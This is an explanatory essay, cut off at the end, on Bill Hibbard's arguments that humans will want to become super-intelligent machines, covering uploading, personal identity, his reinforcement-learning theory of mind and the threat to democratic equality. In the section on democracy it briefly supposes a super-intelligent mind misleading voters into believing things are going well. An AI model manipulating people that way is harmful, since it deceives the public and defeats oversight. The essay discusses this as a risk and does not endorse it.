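# Bill Hibbard on Humans Becoming Super-Intelligent Machines

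## Hibbard's writings and his theory of mind

Bill Hibbard is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who has written since 2001 about how machines more intelligent than people would affect human society. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, he asked whether humans should become super-intelligent machines, meaning artificial minds far more intelligent than any human. He answered that people will want to, but that society should set a condition, because humans are selfish and a selfish mind with that much power would endanger everyone else. His condition, as he worded it by 2008, is that a mind may have much more than human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

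The fear and the remedy both depend on a theory of mind in which motives and abilities are separate components, so a mind can become enormously more capable without any change in what it wants.

### The author and the texts

Hibbard made his name in data visualization. He holds three degrees from the University of Wisconsin, the last a doctorate he received in 1995. According to the alumni magazine On Wisconsin, he joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center in 1978, under Verner Suomi, who oversaw some of the first weather satellites. There he became the principal author of two open-source visualization programs, Vis5D and VisAD. Vis5D turns data that change over time, such as weather simulations, into interactive three-dimensional animations. Hibbard had been interested in artificial intelligence since taking a course in 1969, and it became his main subject late in his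 career. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave him its prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2014.

Hibbard's writings on humans becoming machines are mostly earlier. On *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page listing his work by date, he describes the column of February 2001 as his first publication on intelligent machines and says that it "defines my basic position". The column summarizes a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), whose online version is dated 7 April 2001 and which is named after Wagner's opera about the end of the Norse gods. The finished book appeared in 2002 under the column's title, and Willard McCarty forwarded the publisher's announcement to a mailing list that October, in *new Kluwer books* (2002).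 Hibbard restated his position in an essay of July 2005, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), and in a journal paper of January 2008, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008). In a short paper of January 2010, *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real* (2010), he answers a writer who had likened future enhanced humans to Nietzsche's overhuman. Hibbard replies that enhanced humans will exist, whereas the overhuman is a limit nobody reaches, and that people worried about inequality among enhanced humans will find Hobbes more useful.

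In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard withdrew the technical proposal for safe machines that he had made in 2001, 2004 and 2008. He did not retract his forecast or his theory of mind.

Hibbard's 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, has three main parts and a conclusion. In Part I he argues that humans will create super-intelligent machines, and in Part II that these machines must love all humans. Part III has the question about humans as its title. Its first two chapters are Chapter 14, "Current Connections Between Brains and Machines", and Chapter 15, "Human Minds in Machine Brains". He then forecasts what people will choose in Chapter 16, "Humans Will Want to Become Super-Intelligent Machines", and gives the condition he would set them in Chapter 17, "Super-Intelligent Humans Must Love All Humans".

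The last title extends the demand of Part II from machines to people. Chapter 14, *Current Connections between Brains and Machines* (2002), had no counterpart in the draft of April 2001. Hibbard opens it by imagining a reader who would rather stay in a natural body. He answers that the main issue is whether society should allow anyone to leave their natural body, not what individuals decide for themselves.

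### Augmentation and uploading

Hibbard often mentions augmentation and uploading together. Augmentation means raising a living person's mental ability by connecting the brain to machinery or otherwise altering it. Uploading, which Hibbard also calls migration, means moving or copying a human mind into an artificial brain. An uploaded person, unlike an augmented one, doesn't depend on a biological brain, which is why in 2001 he links the hope of an indefinite life span to artificial brains.

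He borrowed the mechanism for both from the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, who had described it in a 2000 keynote at Siggraph, a computer graphics conference. Swarms of microscopic robots would travel through the blood capillaries to each of the brain's 100 billion neurons and exchange signals with them and with outside machinery. Hibbard wrote that a super-intelligent machine would use these links to learn in full detail how a person's brain works, then offer that brain additional neurons, possibly simulated, to grow into. His evidence that a brain could use them is that brains shift functions to new areas after an injury. This evidence is weak because recovery from injury shows that existing tissue can change its function, often with some loss, but leaves open whether extra neurons would make a healthy brain more intelligent.

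The growth route also makes the two operations harder to tell apart. A person with a few simulated neurons has an augmented brain. If the simulated part keeps growing until the biological part does almost nothing, that person has in effect uploaded, although no one could say exactly when. Copying is a clearer break, but an odd one, since the original person may still exist afterward. Hibbard places uploading by either route late in his account of the future because he expects a super-intelligent machine to read the brain.

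In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, a paper from the same period as the book, Hibbard also thought it likely that scientists would learn to alter genes to produce more intelligent humans before they could build super-intelligent machines. If the genes had to be altered before birth, this would not improve the mind of anyone already alive, so it would count as neither augmentation nor uploading.

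### What a mind consists of

Hibbard builds his theory on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them and penalties weaken it. He credits the computer scientist Eric Baum with arguing that brains learn this way. In 2008 Hibbard divided such a brain into reinforcement values, algorithms for learning behaviour, a simulation model of the world and a discount rate.

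Suppose a woman of 35 has 100 dollars left at the end of the month. She can spend it on a good dinner or put it into a retirement account.

Her *reinforcement values* are what her mind rewards her for. In Hibbard's theory these are the basic motives of behaviour, and in humans they are emotions. They include the pleasure of food, the avoidance of pain, and social feelings such as gratitude, sympathy and guilt. Pension savings matter to her only because they lead to things she values, such as comfort in old age or not being a burden on her children.

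To see that connection, she needs a *simulation model*, a learned model of the world that she uses to predict the effects of her actions. In her model, the account might grow by 4 per cent a year after inflation, so that 100 dollars becomes about 324 in thirty years. The model will also include guesses about her health and job. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard proposes that brains learn such models by predicting their next sensory inputs, with accuracy as the reward.

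The *discount rate* is how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In the usual formula, a reward r that arrives after t years has a present weight of r × (1 − d)^t, where d is the yearly rate. If she discounts by 3 per cent a year, and enjoyment rises in proportion to money, the 324 dollars weigh about 130 today. That is more than the dinner weighs, so she saves. At 10 per cent they weigh about 14, so she goes out to eat, although her values and her picture of the world are the same.

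The *learning algorithm* is whatever changes her behaviour in response to the rewards that follow. Saving is a hard case because the reward comes decades after the act, with thousands of other acts in between, and her brain has to work out which of them produced the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard's conference poster *Why Are We Conscious* (2002) describes one solution that neuroscientists have observed in animals. Certain neurons that release dopamine respond at first to the reward itself. With training, they respond instead to the earlier signal that predicts the reward, and the dopamine strengthens the connection between that signal and the action. This method can work backwards along a chain of actions, because the predicted reward for one step can serve as the reward for the step before it.

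As Hibbard points out, the observed mechanism works only when delays are short and predictable. He proposes that simulation lets it handle longer ones. When the woman pictures herself at 65 with an empty account, the imagined consequence follows the imagined act within seconds, which is soon enough for the mechanism to work. A chess player does something similar when thinking through lines of play without moving a piece. Hibbard also suggests that consciousness evolved as this simulator. The dopamine findings strongly support the mechanism for short, predictable delays, but when he wrote, there was only indirect evidence that it extends to imagined futures. The claim about consciousness is a conjecture that builds on that extension.

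The theory explains some familiar failures. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl held that people who chase immediate pleasure do not find happiness. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard says this is because they give short-term rewards too much weight and have inaccurate models of what will make them happy in the long run. He adds that different processes in one brain discount at different rates: the limbic system responds to immediate threats and rewards, while the prefrontal cortex considers distant consequences. This would explain why someone can resolve in the morning to save money and then spend it by night.

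Hibbard's argument depends on separating motives from abilities. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he defends reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If human minds divide the same way, a better learning algorithm or a richer simulation model would make a person more powerful without making them kinder. It would also be possible, at least in principle, to change a person's values without changing their abilities.

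Real minds may not divide neatly into values and intelligence, and some of the reasons appear in Hibbard's own papers. In 2004 he allowed that what one brain process learns may enter into the reinforcement values of another. A parent's concern for a child, for instance, requires a learned ability to recognize the child. The discount rate is also hard to classify. Hibbard treats it as something a designer can choose, like a value, yet he also remarks that we generally judge people who ignore the future to be not very intelligent, which makes it sound like part of intelligence. These problems don't refute the framework, but they do mean that "same values, more intelligence" describes a simplified mind, and nobody has shown how closely a human mind fits that description.

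### From brains to buildable minds

Hibbard argues in almost every text that it is possible to build a mind, and he gives the argument most fully in the paper on emotions and laws. Damage to particular brain areas goes with particular problems of behaviour, and brain imaging shows particular areas at work during particular tasks. Mental behaviour also matches the activity of neurons that scientists record or stimulate, and the behaviour of simulated neural networks. If minds had no physical explanation, he argues, these correlations would be coincidences, which is absurd. If they do have one, people will eventually learn to build them.

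Some of this evidence is stronger than the word "correlation" suggests. When a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient's experience changes, the result is experimental evidence that the mind depends on the brain. But Hibbard's view has an alternative besides coincidence. Someone who believes that a soul acts through the brain, as a pianist acts through a piano, would also expect brain damage to impair the mind. The best reply is that the soul explains nothing that neurons could not. That is a good reason to side with Hibbard, but it does not show that the opposing view is absurd, as he claims it is.

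The step from explaining a mind to building one is weaker. Meteorologists can explain a hurricane in physical terms, but nobody can make one. John Searle and Roger Penrose, two well-known critics of machine intelligence whom Hibbard answers in a chapter of the 2001 draft, accept that the mind has a physical basis but deny that running a program is enough to produce one. Searle, a philosopher, argues that a program only manipulates symbols and so understands nothing. Penrose, a physicist, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. Correlations between brain and behaviour cannot settle either dispute, because both sides expect them.

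Copying a mind requires much more than building one. An engineer can build an intelligent machine using any design that works, but uploading a particular woman requires capturing whatever makes her mind hers, perhaps down to the strength of individual connections among 100 billion neurons, and knowing which details can safely be left out. Findings about which brain area does what, averaged over many people, are almost no help with this. The argument therefore makes a fair case for artificial minds, but uploading remains a further hope. Hibbard was more cautious in *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, an undated abstract in which he calls it only "plausible" that technology will create artificial minds and a way to augment human ones.

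### How intelligent, and how soon

IQ doesn't help describe minds far beyond the human range, so Hibbard proposes counting how many people a mind can know well. An IQ of 130 is meaningful because it compares a person with other people, and Hibbard concedes that it is hard to say what a machine IQ of a million would mean. He puts the human figure at about 200, a number he takes from the biologist Deric Bownds, who links the growth of early human brains to the advantage of living in groups of roughly that size. A machine that talks to everyone through the internet could know billions of people.

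With eight billion people the ratio is 40 million to one, which understates the difference because Hibbard's machine would also follow people's dealings with one another. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 people and about 32 billion billion among eight billion. Hibbard imagines a mind that grasps all these relationships in a single thought, whereas human economists and sociologists must rely on statistics.

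This is a lopsided measure of general intelligence. A reclusive mathematician would score badly, and a machine might score well by knowing a great many people superficially. Hibbard grants that no single number can capture intelligence, and he chose this one because it bears on power in the human world. It is a sensible choice for that purpose, since a mind that could predict what nearly everyone will buy or vote for would need few other abilities to be powerful.

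Hibbard expected intelligent machines later than Kurzweil, who predicted them in about 30 years, or around 2030 counting from 2000. Hibbard praised Kurzweil's record of predictions but called this one overly optimistic and estimated about 100 years. In the introduction to *Götterdämmerung* (2001), he gave the same estimate for a machine that people would accept as conscious, with super-intelligence to follow shortly afterwards. He did not expect to live to see it, and in the preface he placed the event a few generations away and wished he could be one of those who experience it. In 2005 and 2008, he said only that it would happen during the twenty-first century.

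That forecast was not eccentric. In a 2006 poll listed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, 82 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years or never to arrive. Leading researchers still disagreed widely in 2018, when the writer Martin Ford collected their guesses in a book published by Packt. The guesses ranged from Kurzweil's 2029 to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2200.

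As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. Kurzweil's date for intelligent machines now looks like the better guess. But these systems did not come from copying anyone's brain, so their progress is little evidence of when a person could move into a machine.

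## Why Hibbard expects people to augment or upload themselves

Hibbard predicts that the technology for augmentation and uploading will eventually work, that most people will want it because it offers an indefinite life span and much greater intelligence, and that no democracy will forbid it once most people want it. He makes all three claims in a few paragraphs of the 2001 column and argues further for the last two in the 2008 paper. How many people will want to upload depends partly on the old philosophical question of whether the mind that wakes up in the machine would be the person who went to sleep or someone new.

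### Whether the technology will work

Hibbard relies on Kurzweil's capillary robots to link a brain to machinery. On a slide titled *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* he sums up the choice they would offer as "Either connect or migrate". Kurzweil chose the bloodstream partly because he expected few healthy people to accept brain surgery. His robots would not require surgery, and their owner could order them to leave. In 2000 Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could yet build a robot the size of a blood cell, but he expected engineers to be able to send billions of them through a brain within thirty years.

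In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) pointed out that doctors already used implants to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and that a paralyzed stroke patient was communicating through an electrode and a PC. He predicted that in the 2020s implants would no longer be only for people with disabilities. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, he predicted that by 2030 we would have the means to scan a human brain and re-create its design electronically.

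Implants have improved much since then, but they remain far from what Hibbard describes. In January 2024, the company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person, a paralyzed patient who used it to move a computer cursor. Kurzweil's robots would reach every neuron in the brain, while the Neuralink device has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 100 million of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

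Copying a brain requires a map of it, and the largest detailed maps are also small compared with a human brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain. It contained about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Both teams had to cut the tissue into thin slices. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning.

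These numbers count against Kurzweil's dates more than against Hibbard's forecast. Hibbard allowed about a century for intelligent machines alone, and he expected a super-intelligent machine to do the work of reading the brain. His claim that uploading will "eventually" work is therefore plausible, but it is hard to think of present-day evidence that could refute it, because it sets no firm date and assumes help from such a machine.

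### Whether people will want it

In the 2008 paper, Hibbard argues that the new technologies extend what most people already do. People exercise and pay for medical care to live longer. They read, study and solve puzzles to improve their minds, and they save for retirement so that they can stop working. His slides of the same title describe the benefits as "only extensions of current human aspirations". He expects that once people realize what is possible for themselves or their children, they will let nothing prevent it.

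The argument works well for modest augmentation. An implant that restored memory to someone with dementia would clearly be medicine, and a device that helps a healthy student remember more is not very different. But people who want a goal don't always accept every means to it. Many people who would like to live longer refuse an operation that might help. Neither the column nor the paper cites a survey of what people would accept. Hibbard opens Chapter 14 by imagining a reader who would rather keep a natural body. His forecast comes true only if most such readers change their minds, but instead of giving them a reason to, he turns at once to whether society should allow migration.

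Competition with super-intelligent machines might lead people to augment or upload themselves. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec calls uploading a solution to the "annoying certainty" that these machines will overtake people in every area. He thinks those who don't keep up will miss all the interesting developments. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar position by elimination. He considers four futures for humans alongside super-intelligent machines. Extinction is plainly bad. Isolation would cut people off from progress, like a country that refuses foreign technology. If people lived among the machines as inferiors, their lives might come to matter much less. The remaining option is integration, in which humans become super-intelligent too. Chalmers expects that matching the machines would probably mean giving up the biological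 brain altogether.

The elimination is less decisive than it looks. Most people already live happily without being near the front of any field, and someone might prefer a comfortable life among kind, superior machines to an operation on their brain. But the competitive motive strengthens Hibbard's forecast, because that motive grows as others enhance themselves. A lawyer content with an ordinary mind today may feel differently when every other lawyer in town has a better one. People would then upload under pressure, a less cheerful reason than the one Hibbard gives.

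### Whether the uploaded person would be the same person

Uploading to gain a longer life and a better mind is worthwhile only if the person who uploads is the one who gains them. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether the upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the original person.

In Moravec's version of uploading, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon simulates a small clump of her neurons on a computer. The surgeon gives her a button that switches between the clump and its simulation. She presses it several times, and once she is satisfied that nothing changes, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. By the end her whole mind runs on the computer, although she never lost her train of thought.

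Chalmers concludes that she most likely stays conscious throughout the replacement, assuming that each simulated part behaves exactly like the part it replaces. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, one neuron, or one piece of a neuron, would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, she would at some stage be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely reporting that the colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds such a deep error about one's own experience implausible too.

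This argument is good but not conclusive. Some philosophers, who hold that only living tissue can be conscious, can reply that the patient's reports prove nothing, since the set-up guarantees that she will keep making them whatever happens to her experience. Chalmers admits that the process could logically turn people into zombies, who behave normally but experience nothing. He thinks few people will take this possibility seriously once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains.

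A conscious upload could still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a machine that makes a digital copy of a man called Dave without harming him. Most people would say that the biological Dave is the original, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that the digital Dave is a copy. If the machine had destroyed Dave's brain while copying it, the digital Dave would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him. On this view, a destructive upload kills Dave and leaves behind something like a twin.

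One way to resist is to hold that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them afterwards, so the copy becomes Dave only when the biological Dave is gone. Strangely, whether the digital Dave is Dave would then depend on what happens to another body. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this view, Dave has split, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into separate bodies, and he survives as both, even though two different people can't both be identical to him. This makes it hard to decide which of them owns Dave's house.

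Gradual replacement leads to the opposite conclusion. If surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, he clearly seems to survive the first month, and no later month looks any different, so he still seems to be Dave after 100 months, when none of his original brain is left. A sceptic can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies. But the body also replaces the matter in a brain over the years, and few people think that this is gradually killing them. Surgeons could then do the same work in hours or seconds, making it almost the same as the instant process that seemed to kill him. The sceptic's better reply here is that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

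Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards thinking the same of destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing it. This favours the part of Hibbard's scheme in which the mind grows into new hardware over the part in which a machine copies it. Growth differs from the case Chalmers considers, however, because his surgeons replace neurons, whereas Hibbard's machine adds them. When the biological part of an enlarged brain dies, the person survives only if her memories and habits have already spread into the added part.

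Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. Of those who think personal identity consists in psychological continuity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with only 12 per cent of those who think it depends on the living body. The 2020 survey asked about uploading itself, and about 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival. Philosophers are an unusual group, and they were answering a hypothetical question rather than deciding whether to upload, but the figures show that informed people can fully understand uploading and still regard it as death.

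Hibbard's theory gives a way to estimate how much such doubts would matter. Suppose the woman of 35 who discounts by 3 per cent a year has fifty years left and would enjoy every year equally, whether in her body or in a machine. Her next n years carry 1 − 0.97^n of the weight of an endless life, which is 78 per cent for fifty years. If the procedure will destroy her brain, she should agree to it only if she is at least 78 per cent sure that she would survive as the upload. If she has only five years left, 14 per cent is enough. She could also accept more doubt if greater intelligence made uploaded years more enjoyable. If they were twice as enjoyable, then with fifty years left she would need to be only 39 per cent sure. On these assumptions, the old and the dying would upload first, and many healthy people would wait.

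If people became certain that an upload is a different person, the reasons Hibbard gives for uploading would disappear, because the longer life and greater intelligence would belong to someone else. Some people would still make copies, for instance to finish their work or look after their family, much as people have children or leave money to a foundation. Hibbard's fear would remain, because a copy with a selfish person's motives and a vastly more powerful mind would be just as dangerous whether or not it was the same person.

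Demand for uploading may also depend more on whether people believe they would survive it than on whether they actually would. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will come to regard it as survival, because uploaded friends will say that they are still there and that everything seems the same. He could be right about this even if he is wrong about identity. His prediction helps Hibbard most if small, reversible steps come first, since the first people to upload gradually will have no uploaded friends to reassure them.

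### Whether a democracy would forbid it

Hibbard argued in 2001 that society will not restrict uploading, because most people will eventually want what it offers. He expected people to support a rule that intelligent machines must love humans, just as they support safety standards for cars and household chemicals, because such rules make products serve them better. A ban on uploading, by contrast, would take away something they want for themselves.

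In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for society to relinquish intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He feared that all three could replicate themselves and so escape human control. Hibbard agrees about the danger but replies that voters will not give up the prospect of wealth without work. In 2005, he adds that technical progress will make it ever easier to build such things where no government can detect them. He thinks it safer to develop super-intelligent machines under regulation and use them to find illegal ones.

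The point about wealth doesn't apply to uploading, because a country could let machines do all the work and still forbid its citizens to become machines. The point about detection applies better, but Hibbard's own scheme weakens it. If only a super-intelligent machine can read a brain in enough detail to upload it, a government that controls those machines also controls uploading, at least until someone builds one in secret.

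The political theorist Francis Fukuyama warned in a 2002 book against changing human nature, and considered the transhumanist programme of improving people by technology dangerous. In the 2008 paper, Hibbard grants that it is dangerous, "like most significant ideas", but says that nobody can stop it politically because people's desires for health, long life, less labour and better minds are too strong. He also thinks the benefits are clearly worth the risks. His reply is stronger as an argument that a ban would fail than as an answer to Fukuyama's worry, since he argues in the same paper that laws and morals grow out of a shared human nature and that the new technologies will end it. The two men largely agree about what is at stake, but differ over whether anyone can prevent the change and whether it could turn out well.

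In his book *Robot*, Moravec proposed a compromise in which uploaded humans, whom he calls "Exes" for ex-humans, are banned from Earth and compete with one another in space. Hibbard objects that nobody could enforce the ban forever. This is convincing, since the people left on Earth would have to keep out minds far more capable than their own. But the objection does not extend to a ban on uploading itself, which ordinary police could enforce, if imperfectly, because it would apply to people before they became super-intelligent.

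Hibbard's case against a ban therefore depends mostly on what voters will want, and his reasoning there has a gap. A voter who wants to upload may be even more afraid of other people uploading, and might well support a ban that applied to everyone, just as an athlete who would take drugs to win may prefer a sport in which nobody can. Hibbard himself warns that people who keep their natural brains will be at the mercy of those who don't, which gives voters a reason to support such a ban. He also cites the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents for banning intelligent weapons, so he accepts that governments can sometimes agree to give up a powerful technology. A ban on uploading may be harder to agree on, though, because many more people will want a longer life than want such weapons for themselves.

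Hibbard predicts that democracies will not forbid the technology, and his comparison with medicine supports that prediction better than his claim about majorities does. A legislature that wanted to ban uploading would have to decide where treatment ends. It would hardly forbid an implant that lets a paralyzed man speak, or one that slows dementia, and each new device might differ only slightly from one that doctors already use. By the time anyone proposed a limit, many voters might have relatives whose devices exceeded it. A ban on copying whole brains would be easier to write, because copying is a distinct act. The prediction is therefore more credible for gradual augmentation than for copying. Hibbard does not draw this distinction in 2008. He calls a ban politically impossible, and he prefers regulated development to both a ban and complete freedom.

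## Unequal intelligence, access and democratic control

Hibbard fears that unregulated augmentation and uploading would reverse a long movement towards social equality. In the 2005 essay, he notes that most places have ended slavery, democracies have replaced monarchies, and many countries now provide schooling and welfare for everyone. He attributes this movement to human nature, because people are roughly equal in intelligence and have social feelings such as guilt and gratitude, as well as mental processes that track who is cheating whom. His evidence for those processes is the Wason selection test, a logic puzzle that most people solve only when its wording concerns a social obligation.

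By 2008, Hibbard had a longer list of the assumptions behind the social contract: that people are about equally intelligent, have much the same motives and live for a limited time. Anyone who says that a competitive economy offers equal opportunity assumes equal intelligence. Tax codes are based on the assumption that people share certain motives, and inheritance taxes prevent a family's wealth from growing forever only if its members die.

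Augmentation and uploading would end all three conditions. Some minds would be vastly more intelligent than others and might never die. Their motives could differ too, since a company could build a mind that wants only profit. Hibbard compares this with mining companies that have poisoned people near distant mines, conduct that would horrify their shareholders at home. He concludes that equality will decline unless society changes the social contract.

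### Why equality grew

Hibbard's argument is weakest on what caused equality to grow. In his undated abstract, he calls the uniform spread of mental ability "the source" of the gradual evolution towards equality. But people were presumably no less equal in ability in 1750, when slavery was legal in much of the world, so the spread of ability cannot explain why equality grew when it did. Revolts, abolition campaigns and new institutions explain the timing better. In *Beyond Humanism*, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (2010) credits interest groups that have fought for freedom from interference since the Enlightenment.

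Equal ability may still explain why those struggles could succeed. Several states in the American South made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would have been pointless if slaves could not learn. Frederick Douglass learned anyway, escaped, and became one of the most effective speakers against slavery. Animals have never argued their own case and have only the protection people choose to give them.

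If equal ability is a condition for winning equality but not its cause, a weaker form of Hibbard's conclusion still holds. Institutions might protect ordinary people long after some minds became much more intelligent, but people who lost that protection would have little chance of winning it back. They would depend on the goodwill of the more intelligent. Goodwill is sometimes enough. For example, countries have extended rights to people with severe intellectual disabilities, who could seldom campaign for themselves.

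### The size of the gap

In the 2001 column, Hibbard writes that the highest IQ in history is about 200, only twice the average, whereas the largest computer of the time may have had 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. His slide *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* uses the figure of 100,000. He argues that human intelligence will vary much more widely once minds can move into computers.

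The ratio between two IQ scores means little. Testers convert a person's rank into a score on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. If they had set the average at 500, a person who now scores 200 would be just as intelligent but would score 600, or 1.2 times the average. Only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 on the current scale, so no test could establish such a score. An older method for children divided mental age by actual age, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200. That ratio is meaningful, but it compares ages rather than amounts of intelligence.

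Computing power can be measured in ratios, since one machine can perform twice as many operations per second as another, but it is not intelligence. The largest computer of 2001 could simulate the weather much faster than a desktop machine but was no better at conversation. In Hibbard's own theory, what a mind gains from extra hardware depends on its learning algorithm and its model of the world. He also says that Einstein's brain was about 20 per cent larger than average in the region for visualization and mathematical reasoning, and asks what a brain millions of times larger would mean. One unusual brain cannot show that the extra size caused Einstein's ability. The hardware comparison supports only the narrower point that the skull keeps human brains within a small range of sizes, while nothing similar limits an artificial brain.

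Hibbard has better evidence that people are roughly equal. In 2008 he pointed out that computers had matched the chess skill that sets Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but were far from matching the language and movement skills he shares with everyone. Computers have since become good at language, but the example still shows that the abilities nearly all people share are harder to build than some of the abilities that make a few people famous.

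His measure by the number of people a mind can know well gives a more useful ratio. A mind that knows everyone would exceed an ordinary one by 40 million to one, while a person who can keep up with 400 others exceeds one who can keep up with 100 by only a factor of four. The 2008 paper describes the political effects of the larger gap. Two super-intelligent minds could discuss a whole economy in terms that meant nothing to an ordinary listener. Hibbard expects that if they had ordinary human values, they would exclude less intelligent people from important decisions, as adults now exclude children.

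Democracy has never required voters to understand everything experts say. Most people can't follow a technical argument about interest rates, but they can vote out a government when prices rise. This works as long as voters can tell when things are going badly and rival experts have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. A mind that knew every voter well could persuade them that things were going well when they weren't, which is a more serious danger than a conversation they can't follow.

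### Buying intelligence

Hibbard wrote in 2008 that some people already had nearly a million times the wealth of an average person. That is the ratio of 100 billion dollars to 100,000 dollars. He thought that if such people could buy "commensurately more intelligent brains", use them for their own benefit and live indefinitely, they would eventually own and rule the world.

In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, a talk of under six minutes from August 2011, Hibbard describes a feedback loop between wealth and intelligence. Rich people could pay for larger brains, and the extra intelligence would make them richer still. The most intelligent would come to speak languages that others could never learn, whereas today any English speaker can learn French.

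Long life matters so much because differences in investment returns compound. Suppose the more intelligent of two investors earns 7 per cent a year and the other earns 5 per cent. Over forty years the ratio between their fortunes roughly doubles. Then the richer investor dies, the state taxes the estate and the heirs divide what is left. If both investors live on, the ratio after 400 years is about 1,900 times what it was at the start. Hibbard's loop would increase the ratio further, because the richer investor could buy a larger brain and earn more than 7 per cent.

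The loop continues only if money keeps buying intelligence and intelligence keeps earning money. If a brain ten times larger earned slightly more, but one a hundred times larger earned no more than that, poorer investors could eventually afford the most profitable size, and the ratio would stop growing. Competition might also limit returns, because a brilliant investor profits largely from other people's mistakes and would find fewer to exploit if many investors were brilliant. Hibbard does not estimate where returns would level off, so "own and rule the world" is a possible outcome of his premises but does not necessarily follow from them.

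The talk also covers machines of different intelligence serving different people, which would pose the danger without altering anyone's brain. Something similar already happens on a small scale, because companies charge for AI by use and rich customers can use more of it.

Optimists such as Kurzweil reply that new technology starts out expensive and then becomes cheap enough for everyone. If the price of a given artificial brain halved every two years, one that cost a billion dollars would cost about a thousand dollars forty years later. Ordinary people would benefit enormously. But the rich would pay the lower price too, so someone with a million times as much money could still buy a million times as much brain. Mobile phones became an equalizer partly because nobody can buy a phone a million times better than an ordinary one. The optimists are right about inequality only if extra intelligence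 also makes little practical difference beyond some level. Even then, the first buyers would have had decades to use their advantage.

A government could go further and give everyone the same augmentation while forbidding private upgrades. This would restore rough equality among those who accepted, but it would not remove Hibbard's fear about motives, because people would be as selfish as before and able to do far more harm. It would also leave those who refused at the mercy of those who accepted. Universal access alone would therefore not be enough for Hibbard, who wants to regulate what powerful minds value.

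### The legal position of unmodified people

Hibbard expects people who keep their natural brains to lose legal standing as well as influence. In his 2008 paper, he lists ways the law already distinguishes between people by mental ability. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. Many jurisdictions excuse defendants who did not understand that their actions were wrong because of a mental defect. Many countries have a separate legal system for children, and animals everywhere have a very different status from humans. In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States and other countries forcibly sterilized people with intellectual disabilities. Hibbard infers that a society with an enormous range of intelligence will "certainly" give different rights and responsibilities to different minds.

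"Certainly" is too strong, because these precedents differ in their effects. The 2002 ruling and the insanity defence protect people from punishment, while forced sterilization took away a basic freedom. Children cannot vote but escape most adult penalties. The law also works mainly with thresholds, so an adult with an IQ of 90 has the same vote as one with an IQ of 150. An unmodified woman in Hibbard's future would still meet today's standard for signing a contract, and would lose that right only if lawmakers raised the standard. They might do so, for instance, if ordinary contracts came to depend on concepts that no natural brain could follow. Someone could then argue, perhaps sincerely, that she needed a guardian.

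The comparison with animals is the most worrying. In 2001, Hibbard predicted that people will understand a super-intelligent machine about as well as pets understand people. A well-treated dog lives comfortably but has no say in where it lives or whether it has puppies. In *On Transhumanism*, Sorgner thinks that moral equality could emerge between humans and posthumans, their technologically enhanced successors, and he calls the question of whether it would "central" to any evaluation of the transhumanist programme. Intelligence need not determine moral worth, and many people already deny that it does, but unmodified humans could not enforce that principle against minds that ignored it.

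### Hobbes or Nietzsche

Hibbard's answer to this problem is a new social contract, which is why he preferred Hobbes to Nietzsche in *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real* (January 2010). He was responding to Sorgner's argument in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism* (2009) that the posthuman resembles the overhuman at a fundamental level.

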